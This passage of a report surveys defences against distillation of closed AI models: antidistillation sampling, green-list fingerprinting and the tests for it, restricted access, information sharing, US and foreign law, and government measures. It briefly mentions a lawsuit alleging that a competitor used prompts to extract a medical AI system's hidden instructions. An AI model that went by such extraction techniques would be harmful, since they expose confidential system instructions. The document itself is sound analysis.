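| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| Making 30% of answers wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |

Removing the working more than halved the student's mathematics score, and Jiang reports that the student ended up worse than before training. Programming scores showed no such drop, probably because finished code already contains the solution. The teacher's fall to 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working from a finished reply shouldn't change the answer at the end. The deletion may have lost or garbled many answers, which would also have spoiled the student's training data. The experiment would then overstate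 both the protection and the harm to customers.

### Altered answers

The other defences in the table had little effect on the student. Making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the teacher's mathematics score by almost a quarter, but the student's by only about one point. When a second model paraphrased the answers, the student's mathematics score rose slightly, although differences this small are probably noise. Jiang argues that a student can still learn from a rewritten answer if it is correct and keeps its original meaning.

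Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family. The student was already a capable post-trained model, so it may have had little to gain from the teacher, leaving the defences little to prevent. However, Jiang trained the student on every answer without checking it, and a developer who checked answers before training would be harder to stop.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes altering the teacher's text during generation. At each step, the method favours tokens that are plausible outputs for the teacher but would make a student trained on them worse. The provider doesn't know which model the student will be, so it uses a small model as a proxy.

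Before serving any customers, the provider measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a set of problems. It then computes the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would raise the loss fastest. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, so that the copy is slightly worse at the problems. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both copies compute the probability of every candidate $y$, given the text $x$ so far, and the candidate's score is

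$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x;\, \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(y \mid x;\, \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The score is positive if the worse copy finds the token more probable than the original does. The teacher then draws its next token from the adjusted distribution

$$p'(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p^{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{T} + \lambda \hat\Delta(y)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

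The score estimates how much harm a token would do as training data. Training the proxy on $y$ moves its weights in the direction $\nabla \log p(y)$, which changes the loss in proportion to the inner product $\langle \nabla \ell, \nabla \log p(y) \rangle$. Computing this directly would take a separate calculation for each of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. But the inner product is also the rate at which $\log p(y)$ changes as the weights move along $g$, and running the two copies of the proxy once each gives that rate for all the tokens at once.

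In the pen problem, suppose the teacher has written "four packs of ten make 40, which leaves". It gives "12" a 60% probability of coming next, "a" (as in "a remainder of 12") 30%, and all other tokens together 10%. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is $-0.5$ for "12", $+0.5$ for "a" and zero for the rest, then at $T=1$ the new probabilities are 38%, 52% and 10%. The sentence can still end correctly, but over a long solution many such choices produce text that moves a student's weights in the wrong direction.

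Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs as the teacher, a small Qwen model as the proxy and a small Llama model as the student. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the test problems, while the student scored lower than it had before training. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its choices more random, hurt the student about as much only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a provider can't know which model a rival will train.

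The protection was much weaker when the Oxford researchers added RL. They used even smaller models and tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After RL, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered text and did better than a model trained with RL alone. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but only because the teacher had become so inaccurate. Few companies would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy in a product they sell.

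Defenses against distillation can make a model less useful to customers even when its answers remain accurate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher model using antidistillation sampling could answer an English question correctly but switch to another language during its reasoning. This makes the reasoning harder for another model to learn from, but also harder for a customer to follow.

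Researchers have since tried to make the changes less intrusive. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a reasoning trace, which makes the defence harder to notice. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't suffer. It reports success against students with up to 32 billion weights, far larger than those in the Oxford experiments. But by the Oxford researchers' argument, much of the protection would disappear after RL if the rewritten trace preserves the information in the original.

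### The agencies' advice to alter answers secretly

The US agencies' September 2026 advisory recommended that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected extraction attempts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. Providers would not tell the suspected customer, because a real extractor could then find a way around the defence, but they would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes. According to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), the advice applies to requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious.

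The published tests give little reason to expect this to work well. Changing the style or the line of reasoning resembles paraphrasing, which didn't hold back Jiang's student model. Shallower reasoning might work better, but it would also do the most harm to a wrongly suspected customer. The agencies themselves report that, to detect such countermeasures, Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect.

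If a provider secretly gives a customer worse answers, the customer may build them into software or research. Unlike someone whose account is blocked, they can't complain, because they don't know what the provider has done. The same could happen to people who bought access from a reseller without knowing that its other customers were collecting training data. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any honest heavy user may reasonably wonder whether a provider is degrading their answers.

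If a provider acted only on high-confidence cases, it would harm fewer honest customers but stop less extraction. It could limit the harm further by having a person review each case and by removing the charge for altered answers, though neither step would help a customer who had already relied on a bad answer.

### Restricted models

Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't query, so developers can prevent distillation by restricting access. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a step in this direction. Companies also hold models back for other reasons, so an unreleased model wasn't necessarily withheld to prevent distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal Anthropic model, known as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

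When a developer restricts a model, it loses sales, and many honest customers lose access. A narrower restriction reduces both losses. The Oxford paper cites an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5's block on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from using the model to improve the cyber skills of its own. Such blocks work best for skills that are dangerous and that few customers need. A company could hardly block programming questions, since programming is among the main things its customers pay for.

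A developer can also offer a model only inside its own products, where it controls the tools and can see whole sessions. Users still receive the model's answers, and the American agencies list Anthropic's Claude Code among MiniMax's sources. Restricting the newest model leaves older ones on sale, and the experiments with open-weight teachers suggest that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

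### Fingerprints in a model's answers

A provider that can't prevent extraction may still be able to detect it after a rival releases a model. One way is to plant a fingerprint, a statistical mark that passes from the teacher's text into any model trained on enough of it. Before the teacher generates each token, the provider feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which always gives the same random-looking output for the same input. That output selects part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and the provider makes the green tokens slightly more probable. A student trained on the text then becomes slightly more likely to produce the same tokens in the same contexts.

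The simplest version gives every green token an equal boost, even if it makes no sense in the sentence. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, found a more efficient rule by adapting antidistillation sampling. Instead of looking for tokens that would harm a student, they look for those that would most strengthen its preference for green tokens. With an approximation that treats changes to all the tokens' raw scores as equally important, the calculation reduces to

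$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability a proxy model assigns to token $t$, $S$ is the green list, $L$ is the total probability of all green tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise. The provider multiplies $\Delta_t$ by a chosen strength and adds the result to the teacher's log-probability for that token.

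Suppose the proxy gives "12" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.3 and "twelve" 0.1, and that "12" and "twelve" are green. Then $L$ is 0.7 and the three scores are $+0.18$, $-0.21$ and $+0.03$. Most of the boost goes to "12", the more likely green word, and a very unlikely green word would get almost none.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, conversation and programming, using students from the proxy's family and from another family. On grade-school mathematics, their rule gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the simple version, with the teacher equally accurate in both cases. A p-value is the probability of seeing a preference at least this strong if the student had not been trained on marked outputs. A value of 0.01 might justify an investigation but is weak grounds for a public accusation, since a provider that tested 100 models that had not been trained on its outputs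 would expect about one such result.

### How the test works

To test a suspected student, the provider gives it many passages and checks how often its next token is green. Suppose the green list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, so that 25% of tokens should be green by chance, and that 2,700 of 10,000 tokens are green, or 27%. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{0.27 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 10{,}000}} \approx 4.6$$

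Chance alone would produce a result this high only about twice in a million tests. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, which assumes less about how the values are distributed. For $n$ tokens, an observed green share $g$ and an expected share $\gamma$, it gives

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2} = e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,000. A real provider could use more tokens to reach the same certainty as the first calculation.

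Both calculations assume that the 10,000 tokens are independent pieces of evidence. If a student repeats a phrase, the hash function selects the same green list each time, so a single coincidence is counted repeatedly. Xu and colleagues therefore use only passages that end in different tokens. If the 10,000 tokens were really 1,000 phrases repeated ten times, the correct $z$ would be about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high 7% of the time. The key must also be independent of the student if the student wasn't trained on the provider's outputs, so the provider can't try many keys and report only the best result.

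Open weights make this test easier because the tester can read the exact probability that the model gives to green tokens. With a closed model, the tester has to generate text and count the green tokens in it. An outside expert could also run the test, but would need the provider's secret key.

The mark weakens when only part of the student's training data carries it, as Xu and colleagues found by mixing marked and unmarked answers. If this cuts the excess of green tokens from 2 percentage points to 0.5, $z$ in the example falls to 1.2, and the tester needs 16 times as many tokens to raise it to 4.6 again. This is feasible with open weights. Rewriting is a more serious problem, because rephrasing the text often removes statistical marks. If the closed model only grades the student's attempts, the training data contains hardly any marked text.

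Fingerprinting can also give customers worse answers. In the mixing experiment, the teacher's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 52%, a poor score for a reasoning model. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers sent to suspected extractors. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected would still get altered text, though a mild fingerprint should harm them less than deliberately shallow reasoning.

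### Tests without a planted mark

Most of the answers that companies have already collected probably carry no fingerprint, so investigators need other ways to examine existing models. One is a membership test, which they can use to try to establish whether a text was in a model's training data. If the model's weights are open, an investigator can calculate the probability it assigns to each token of a logged Claude answer. Unusually high probabilities might mean that the model was trained on that answer.

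Membership tests on large language models mostly do little better than chance, according to the research that Xu and colleagues review. Each text usually appears only a few times among trillions of training tokens, and a model may assign a text high probability just because the text is predictable. Exact copying isn't reliable evidence either, because models fail to reproduce much of their training data and sometimes produce passages that weren't in it.

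A provider could make the comparison fairer by testing many texts together. It could compare the answers that a suspected network collected with new answers from the same closed model to similar prompts. If the suspected student model consistently assigns higher probability to the collected answers, a general resemblance to the closed model can't explain the difference. The two sets would have to match closely in subject, difficulty and date, and outside experts could check the result only if the provider gave them access to its logs.

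All these tests are harder to interpret because a student model can learn from Claude's text indirectly, for example through another open-weight model. Even a clear fingerprint would show only that the student had learned from marked text, not that its developer had collected that text through fraudulent accounts. Using a separate key for each suspected network would narrow down the source, although someone could still have sold the data on.

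A student trained on several teachers is also harder to trace. If it learned from Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, its style may not closely resemble any of them, and the teachers may already resemble one another because they share training data. Planted marks work better here because each provider can test separately for its own key. Without such marks, investigators would ideally compare the student with an otherwise identical model that had not trained on the suspected text, but usually only the student's developer could make one.

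### Sharing information between companies

A network that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini may look small to each provider. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of extraction with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Such indicators might include an internet address, a payment pattern or a repeated prompt template, which another provider could look for in its own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company also shares intelligence about other kinds of misuse.

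The leading American developers can coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum. Its public brief gives them common names for extraction methods and a list of the skills that extractors usually target, from mathematical reasoning to image interpretation. This helps companies recognise that they are seeing the same activity. The brief does not set out a procedure for exchanging account data, and according to SecureWorld, competing laboratories still lack an established sharing mechanism. The agencies' call for more sharing does not specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. This gap is significant because antitrust law limits what competitors may exchange.

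According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House plans to tell American AI companies about foreign extraction attempts and help them coordinate their defences. Government intelligence could connect accounts that no company can link from its own records. But sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. If several providers acted on one company's false alarm, an honest customer could lose access to all the leading closed models at once.

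## What contract, copyright and trade secret law cover

A provider can also sue if it finds that a rival trained a model on its answers. Suppose a Chinese developer buys access to Claude or GPT through a reseller, trains a model on the answers and publishes the weights, and an American start-up then builds a product on those weights. Under American law, the provider has a fairly good claim against the reseller, an uncertain one against the developer and a very weak one against the start-up. The claims weaken at each step because the law mostly regulates how people obtain a closed model's answers and gives the provider little control over the text after selling it.

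### The terms of service

The main American providers all forbid customers to build competing models. The table quotes Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). For OpenAI, it quotes the *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, and the May 2025 version of the services agreement, which covers businesses and API customers. A newer version of the services agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents.

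| Terms | What the customer may not do | Who owns the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses and API | access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | the customer |
| OpenAI, individuals | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | the user |
| OpenAI, businesses and API | use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | the customer |
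| Google, Gemini API | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | Google claims no ownership |

OpenAI's business agreement lets customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models. It also lets customers customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Neither permission covers a general-purpose model with published weights.

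Anthropic and Google restrict the purpose for which a customer uses the service, while OpenAI restricts what the customer does with the output. Suppose a company uses Claude to answer customers' emails and decides a year later to train a model on the stored replies. It could argue that it never accessed Claude to build a competitor, but that argument would not help if the replies came from GPT.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The reseller agreed to the provider's terms when it opened its accounts, and it breaks several other clauses. Anthropic forbids customers to resell access without approval or to help anyone else train a competing model, and OpenAI forbids them to trade API keys. A developer that dealt only with the reseller may have agreed to nothing. To hold the developer to its terms, the provider would have to show that the reseller acted as the developer's agent or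 that the developer's own staff had opened accounts. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, which is the kind of evidence it would need.

The terms of use also don't bind someone who obtains the text without agreeing to them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of a user who posts a model's outputs online, where a competitor who has no agreement with the provider finds them and trains on them.

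### Why providers have rarely enforced their terms

When Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, published their article in December 2024, no developer had tried to enforce such terms through damages or an injunction. Developers had only suspended some accounts. Henderson and Lemley think this is because the companies' legal case is weak. They don't think the cost of litigation explains it, because the companies are among the largest in the world.

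The main difficulty is copyright preemption. In the United States, contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. So if nobody owns the copyright in a text, a court may refuse to let a contract give someone the same control over copying it. American courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that the social network X couldn't use its terms to stop a company copying public posts that X didn't own. The second case looks more like distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic also disclaim ownership of the text they want to control. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a paper on collecting training data with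 little legal risk, warns developers that contract claims may survive even where copyright claims fail.

Copyright preemption is mainly a risk for the ban on training. It is less of a problem for rules against giving false registration details, reselling access or evading usage limits, because those rules govern access to a service, which copyright doesn't cover. A provider would therefore do better to sue over the fraudulent accounts than over the model trained on outputs obtained through them.

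But the damages could be small. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit what either side can owe the other to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. If a reseller's accounts had paid $10 million in that time, Anthropic could recover at most $10 million for breach of contract, no matter how many sales it lost to the new model. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and a fraud claim might avoid it. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement lets it claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the ban on competing models, and removes the limit on total damages if the breach was wilful. OpenAI's terms for individuals limit only its own liability.

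Even with a better clause, OpenAI would have to prove its loss. The customer paid for the answers, so the loss consists of business that went to the student model instead. It is hard to say how much of that business resulted from training on GPT's answers, because that depends on how much distillation contributes to a model, which is disputed, as described earlier.

Both companies' terms send most disputes to private arbitration but allow either side to ask a court for an injunction. A court could order a reseller to stop, but an injunction would be hard to enforce against a developer in China and couldn't retrieve weights that other people had already downloaded.

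Contract suits are more practical between companies that have negotiated a licence and know each other. Fastcase, an American supplier of legal data, sued the legal AI company Alexi in 2025 for allegedly using licensed data to build a rival product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes Fastcase's claims for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation and violation of the federal trademark and false-advertising law. Alexi did not dispute that the companies had a contract, but it denied any breach and argued that the licence had never ruled out such use.

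### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright would suit a provider better than contract, because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the provider's terms. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and GPT's answers are not written by anyone at OpenAI. A customer who contributes enough creative work to an answer might own the copyright in part of it, but that would not give the provider any rights.

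OpenAI and Anthropic assign to the customer any rights they hold in their models' answers. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it could argue that a reseller who broke them never acquired those rights. This argument helps Anthropic only if copyright protects the answers.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects even a model's weights, since a court could regard them as purely functional. The question hardly matters for distillation, because the student's developer never copies the teacher's weights. Patents are no more promising. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, points out that Google and others, not Anthropic, own the patents related to distillation. Enforcing a patent on a model's architecture would probably require proof that the student has the patented internal design,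 and similar behaviour isn't enough.

If a court found that copyright protected a model's answers, the developer that trained on them would probably plead fair use, the American defence that AI companies rely on when authors sue them. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. If Anthropic sued a developer for training on Claude's answers, it would have to explain why that was unfair when training on novels was fair, and authors could use its explanation against it in their own lawsuits.

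Anthropic's best argument against a fair-use defence is probably that the student model competes with its own. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of a company that had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a service it meant to compete with. The tool wasn't generative AI, so the ruling may carry less weight for language models. But a student model that competes directly with its teacher fits the reasoning in *Ross* better than a chatbot trained on novels does.

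Anthropic could also object to how the developer obtained the text, but authors have made the same argument against Anthropic. It agreed to pay them $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether a model sold to the public can be a trade secret

Google's security researchers describe the cloning of models through their APIs as "IP theft". If copyright doesn't apply, the phrase has to refer mainly to trade secrets. American law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company breaks the law if it acquires such information through "improper means", which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage but not reverse engineering (studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works).

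A trade secret claim requires a secret, so deception alone isn't enough, even if fraudulent accounts look like misrepresentation. A competitor who gives a false name to enter a shop doesn't steal a secret by reading the price tags. Jenkins thinks it is a stretch to call a model's answers secret when thousands of users can get them. Anthropic's terms make a secrecy claim harder still, because they classify the answers as the customer's confidential information.

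A provider would do better to argue that the secret is the model behind the answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes this theory, in which the secret is everything the model learned in training. The owner sells access to the model but never hands it over. On this view, distillation is more like copying a machine that the owner keeps locked away than taking apart one that he sells.

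*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a Legal Layer newsletter essay for software developers, examines the closest decided case, *Compulife v. Newman*. A competitor of Compulife used automated programs to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website and rebuild the database behind it. Anyone could get a single quote free, but the courts treated the whole collection as a trade secret because nobody could have gathered it by hand. An appeals court upheld the competitor's liability in 2024.

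Like Compulife's competitor, a developer that collects millions of answers through false accounts depends on automation and large numbers. But the competitor acquired the secret itself, record by record, whereas a student model learns to behave like its teacher without acquiring the teacher's weights, training data or code. Defence lawyers would call this reverse engineering, and Legal Layer acknowledges that this is a good argument that no court has tested.

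Legal Layer responds that the exception for reverse engineering protects only people who hold a product free of restrictions. On that reading, a customer who knowingly breaks a ban on distillation would lose the protection. Courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, but breaching one normally leads to a contract claim, not a trade secret claim. If every breach also made reverse engineering trade secret theft, companies could change what a federal statute prohibits through their terms of service. Legal Layer's argument is more convincing when a developer uses false identities or evades the provider's controls, because the statute arguably covers that conduct whatever the contract says. Even then, the provider has to identify a secret that the developer obtained.

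Hidden reasoning traces are probably the best candidate for trade secret protection. Providers withhold them and can therefore show that they tried to keep them secret. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. A court would have to decide how closely such a reconstruction must match the original.

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025, accusing it of using prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. The Rutgers law school's intellectual property site presented the case as a test of whether extracting data from a generative AI system counts as misappropriation. Hidden instructions make a simpler case than distillation, because they are a specific text that the owner never meant users to see.

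Finally, the provider would have to prove that the developer used the secret. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI over employees who had moved between the companies. xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to take xAI's secrets or received them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that a later stage might have been harder, because xAI would have had to show that a particular file or method had shaped a finished model. In a distillation case, the provider could use its logs to prove which answers left its servers, and a fingerprint to help show that the student had trained on them.

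### False accounts and bypassed limits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Henderson and Lemley expect it to give providers limited help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer didn't violate the Act by searching a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who breaches Anthropic's contract by training a model on Claude's answers doesn't violate the Act.

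A developer is in a worse legal position if it returns under false names after the provider has blocked it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A provider can therefore strengthen its case by expressly withdrawing permission in a letter to the company it suspects. It would still have to connect that company to later traffic from a reseller. The case would be much simpler if the company had used stolen passwords.

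The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Like copyright itself, it is poorly suited to preventing training on a closed model's answers, because the answers behind those controls probably aren't copyrighted works.

### Antitrust and the sharing of information

Antitrust law may make the providers' terms harder to enforce, because a ban on building competitors restricts competition by design. Henderson and Lemley think courts could refuse to enforce such clauses on antitrust grounds, or under a doctrine against using intellectual property rights to control more than they cover. They think these clauses are even less likely to be enforced than rules against harmful uses. An antitrust challenger would usually have to show that the provider had market power, which is uncertain while several companies sell similar models.

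Antitrust law also limits what the providers may agree among themselves. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The technical indicators of extraction that Anthropic says it shares are similar to that information, but prices, product plans and lists of ordinary customers are not. It would be riskier for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree to refuse service to a named company than to exchange warnings and decide separately whether to serve it, because a court might see the agreement as a boycott by competitors.

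The providers' own contracts may further restrict what they can share. Anthropic promises to keep customers' prompts and answers confidential and to share them only with its employees, agents and advisers, unless the law requires further disclosure. This promise could cover a distinctive prompt, but doesn't obviously cover an internet address. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, once the company has suspended or ended a customer's access, it may share information about abusive content if reasonably necessary to protect its services or others.

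### Europe and China

Contracts may be more useful to providers in Europe than in the United States. Irish law governs Anthropic's agreements with European business customers, so American copyright preemption doesn't arise. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the EU's database law doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. Jenkins considers it debatable whether bans on competing models could count as unfair under the EU's unfair terms law, but that law protects consumers, so it would hardly help a company training a rival model.

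EU trade secret law also permits reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract forbids it. Legal Layer discusses two European copyright rules. One allows text and data mining of works to which a person has lawful access, unless the owner has opted out. The other protects databases that required substantial investment. Neither clearly applies to distillation. The mining rule matters only if copyright or a similar right protects the model's answers, and the database right protects investment in gathering existing material, whereas a model creates its answers.

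The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid training on another model's outputs or require the other company's consent. It requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template for this summary covers synthetic data, including data from distillation. Open-weight developers can be exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but they must still publish the summary. If the summary discloses distillation, it could give the provider of the original model evidence for a contract claim. The Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic data towards the total that can bring a model under its stricter rules for systemic risk.

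China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law may offer a different kind of claim. As revised in 2025, it forbids businesses to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using false accounts to collect a model's outputs fits this wording quite well. An American provider would still have to persuade a Chinese court that answers generated on request were data it held, and that it suffered harm in a market where it doesn't sell the model. Copyright looks less promising, because when the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, it gave the right to the user who had written the prompts, not to the model's developer.

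### The company that builds on the weights

The American start-up at the end of the chain never accepted the provider's terms for the answers used to train the student model, and copyright probably protects neither those answers nor what the student learned from them. The start-up may well be a Claude customer itself, but the ban in Anthropic's terms on using Claude to build a competitor, or to help someone else build one, doesn't cover using a model that another company has already finished.

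Trade secret law is the main remaining risk, because it can apply to people who knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained a secret improperly. American agencies have publicly accused Moonshot and MiniMax of training particular models on Claude's answers, so a start-up that uses those models can no longer easily claim it had no reason for suspicion. But suspecting distillation is not the same as knowing that a secret was stolen, and no court has established that distillation takes a trade secret. Legal Layer calls the burden of proof "incredibly high" where data has been published, mixed and repackaged.

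Publication also weakens a trade secret claim. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to bar a man from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. If a student model's weights did contain trade secrets about Claude, those secrets would be on thousands of computers within days of release. The developer that published the weights might owe damages, but the provider would have trouble stopping everyone else from using the secrets.

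Legal Layer warns that anyone who builds on a model trained in breach of Meta's older Llama licence also violates that licence. Henderson and Lemley's analysis suggests otherwise. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a licence is only a contract and binds only the people who accepted it. A start-up that downloads Llama accepts Meta's terms, but one that downloads another developer's model doesn't automatically become liable for that developer's breach.

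Larger customers can ask a model's supplier to guarantee that it didn't break another company's terms when training the model, and to cover the cost of any claims. Legal Layer provides a sample clause but notes that the value of such a guarantee depends on the supplier's honesty and finances. Someone who downloads the weights usually gets no guarantee. For that user, new sanctions or procurement rules could matter more than a lawsuit by Anthropic or OpenAI.

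## Government measures and their enforcement

A government can act against a foreign developer where a private lawsuit would probably fail. The United States can cut a company off from American technology or freeze its money without first persuading a court that distillation is theft. By December 2026, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies by name, but their response was mostly guidance, warnings and proposed laws.

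| Measure (2026) | Target | What it requires | Legal force | Status in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4, 23 April | foreign distillation campaigns | agencies share information, help companies coordinate and explore penalties | policy statement, binds no company | in effect |
| H.R. 8283, introduced 15 April | foreign extractors and account resellers | an assessment, a public list and a vote on trade restrictions | none until enacted | not yet law |
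| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June | threats to American AI technology | agencies form partnerships with willing companies | binds agencies only | 120-day deadline has passed |
| Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat, 21 July | Chinese developers that relied on "theft" | nothing | none | no sanctions reported |
| Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September | six named Chinese companies | nothing, but recommends defences | guidance | published |

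### The White House memoranda

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the memorandum's four commitments. The government would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last could hurt a foreign developer, and it doesn't commit the government to any specific action. Defense One (2026) notes that the memorandum names no company.

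In June President Trump signed a broader order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). One clause gives the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the companies' AI technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share intelligence, run joint security tests and help vet staff, but a company can decline all of this.

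### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 would add penalties. Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extractor must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Because breaking the terms is enough, a foreign company that opened an account in its own name and trained on the answers would count as an attacker without deceiving anybody. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that federal sanctions would depend on private contracts,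 which differ between providers and change often. She would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

The bill covers foreign companies anywhere, but no American ones. A French start-up that trained a model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms would be an "entity of concern", but Elon Musk's xAI would not, although he has testified that it partly distilled OpenAI's models.

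The government could infer a company's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its requests, from their concentration on particular skills, and from how well they match another model's development schedule. Anthropic cited the same kinds of evidence against MiniMax. Such evidence can show that someone was probably collecting training data, but it is less useful for identifying which model was trained on the data.

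If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the government would have until 29 June 2027 to assess who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the accounts. It would have until 29 July to report to Congress. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year. A committee of officials would have to vote by 29 July on adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

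The compulsory vote applies only to attacks that take place after the initial assessment is complete, so the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 would not trigger it. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about a month of new activity. The bill's optional sanctions do cover earlier attacks, and the Commerce Department can already put companies on the Entity List under existing law.

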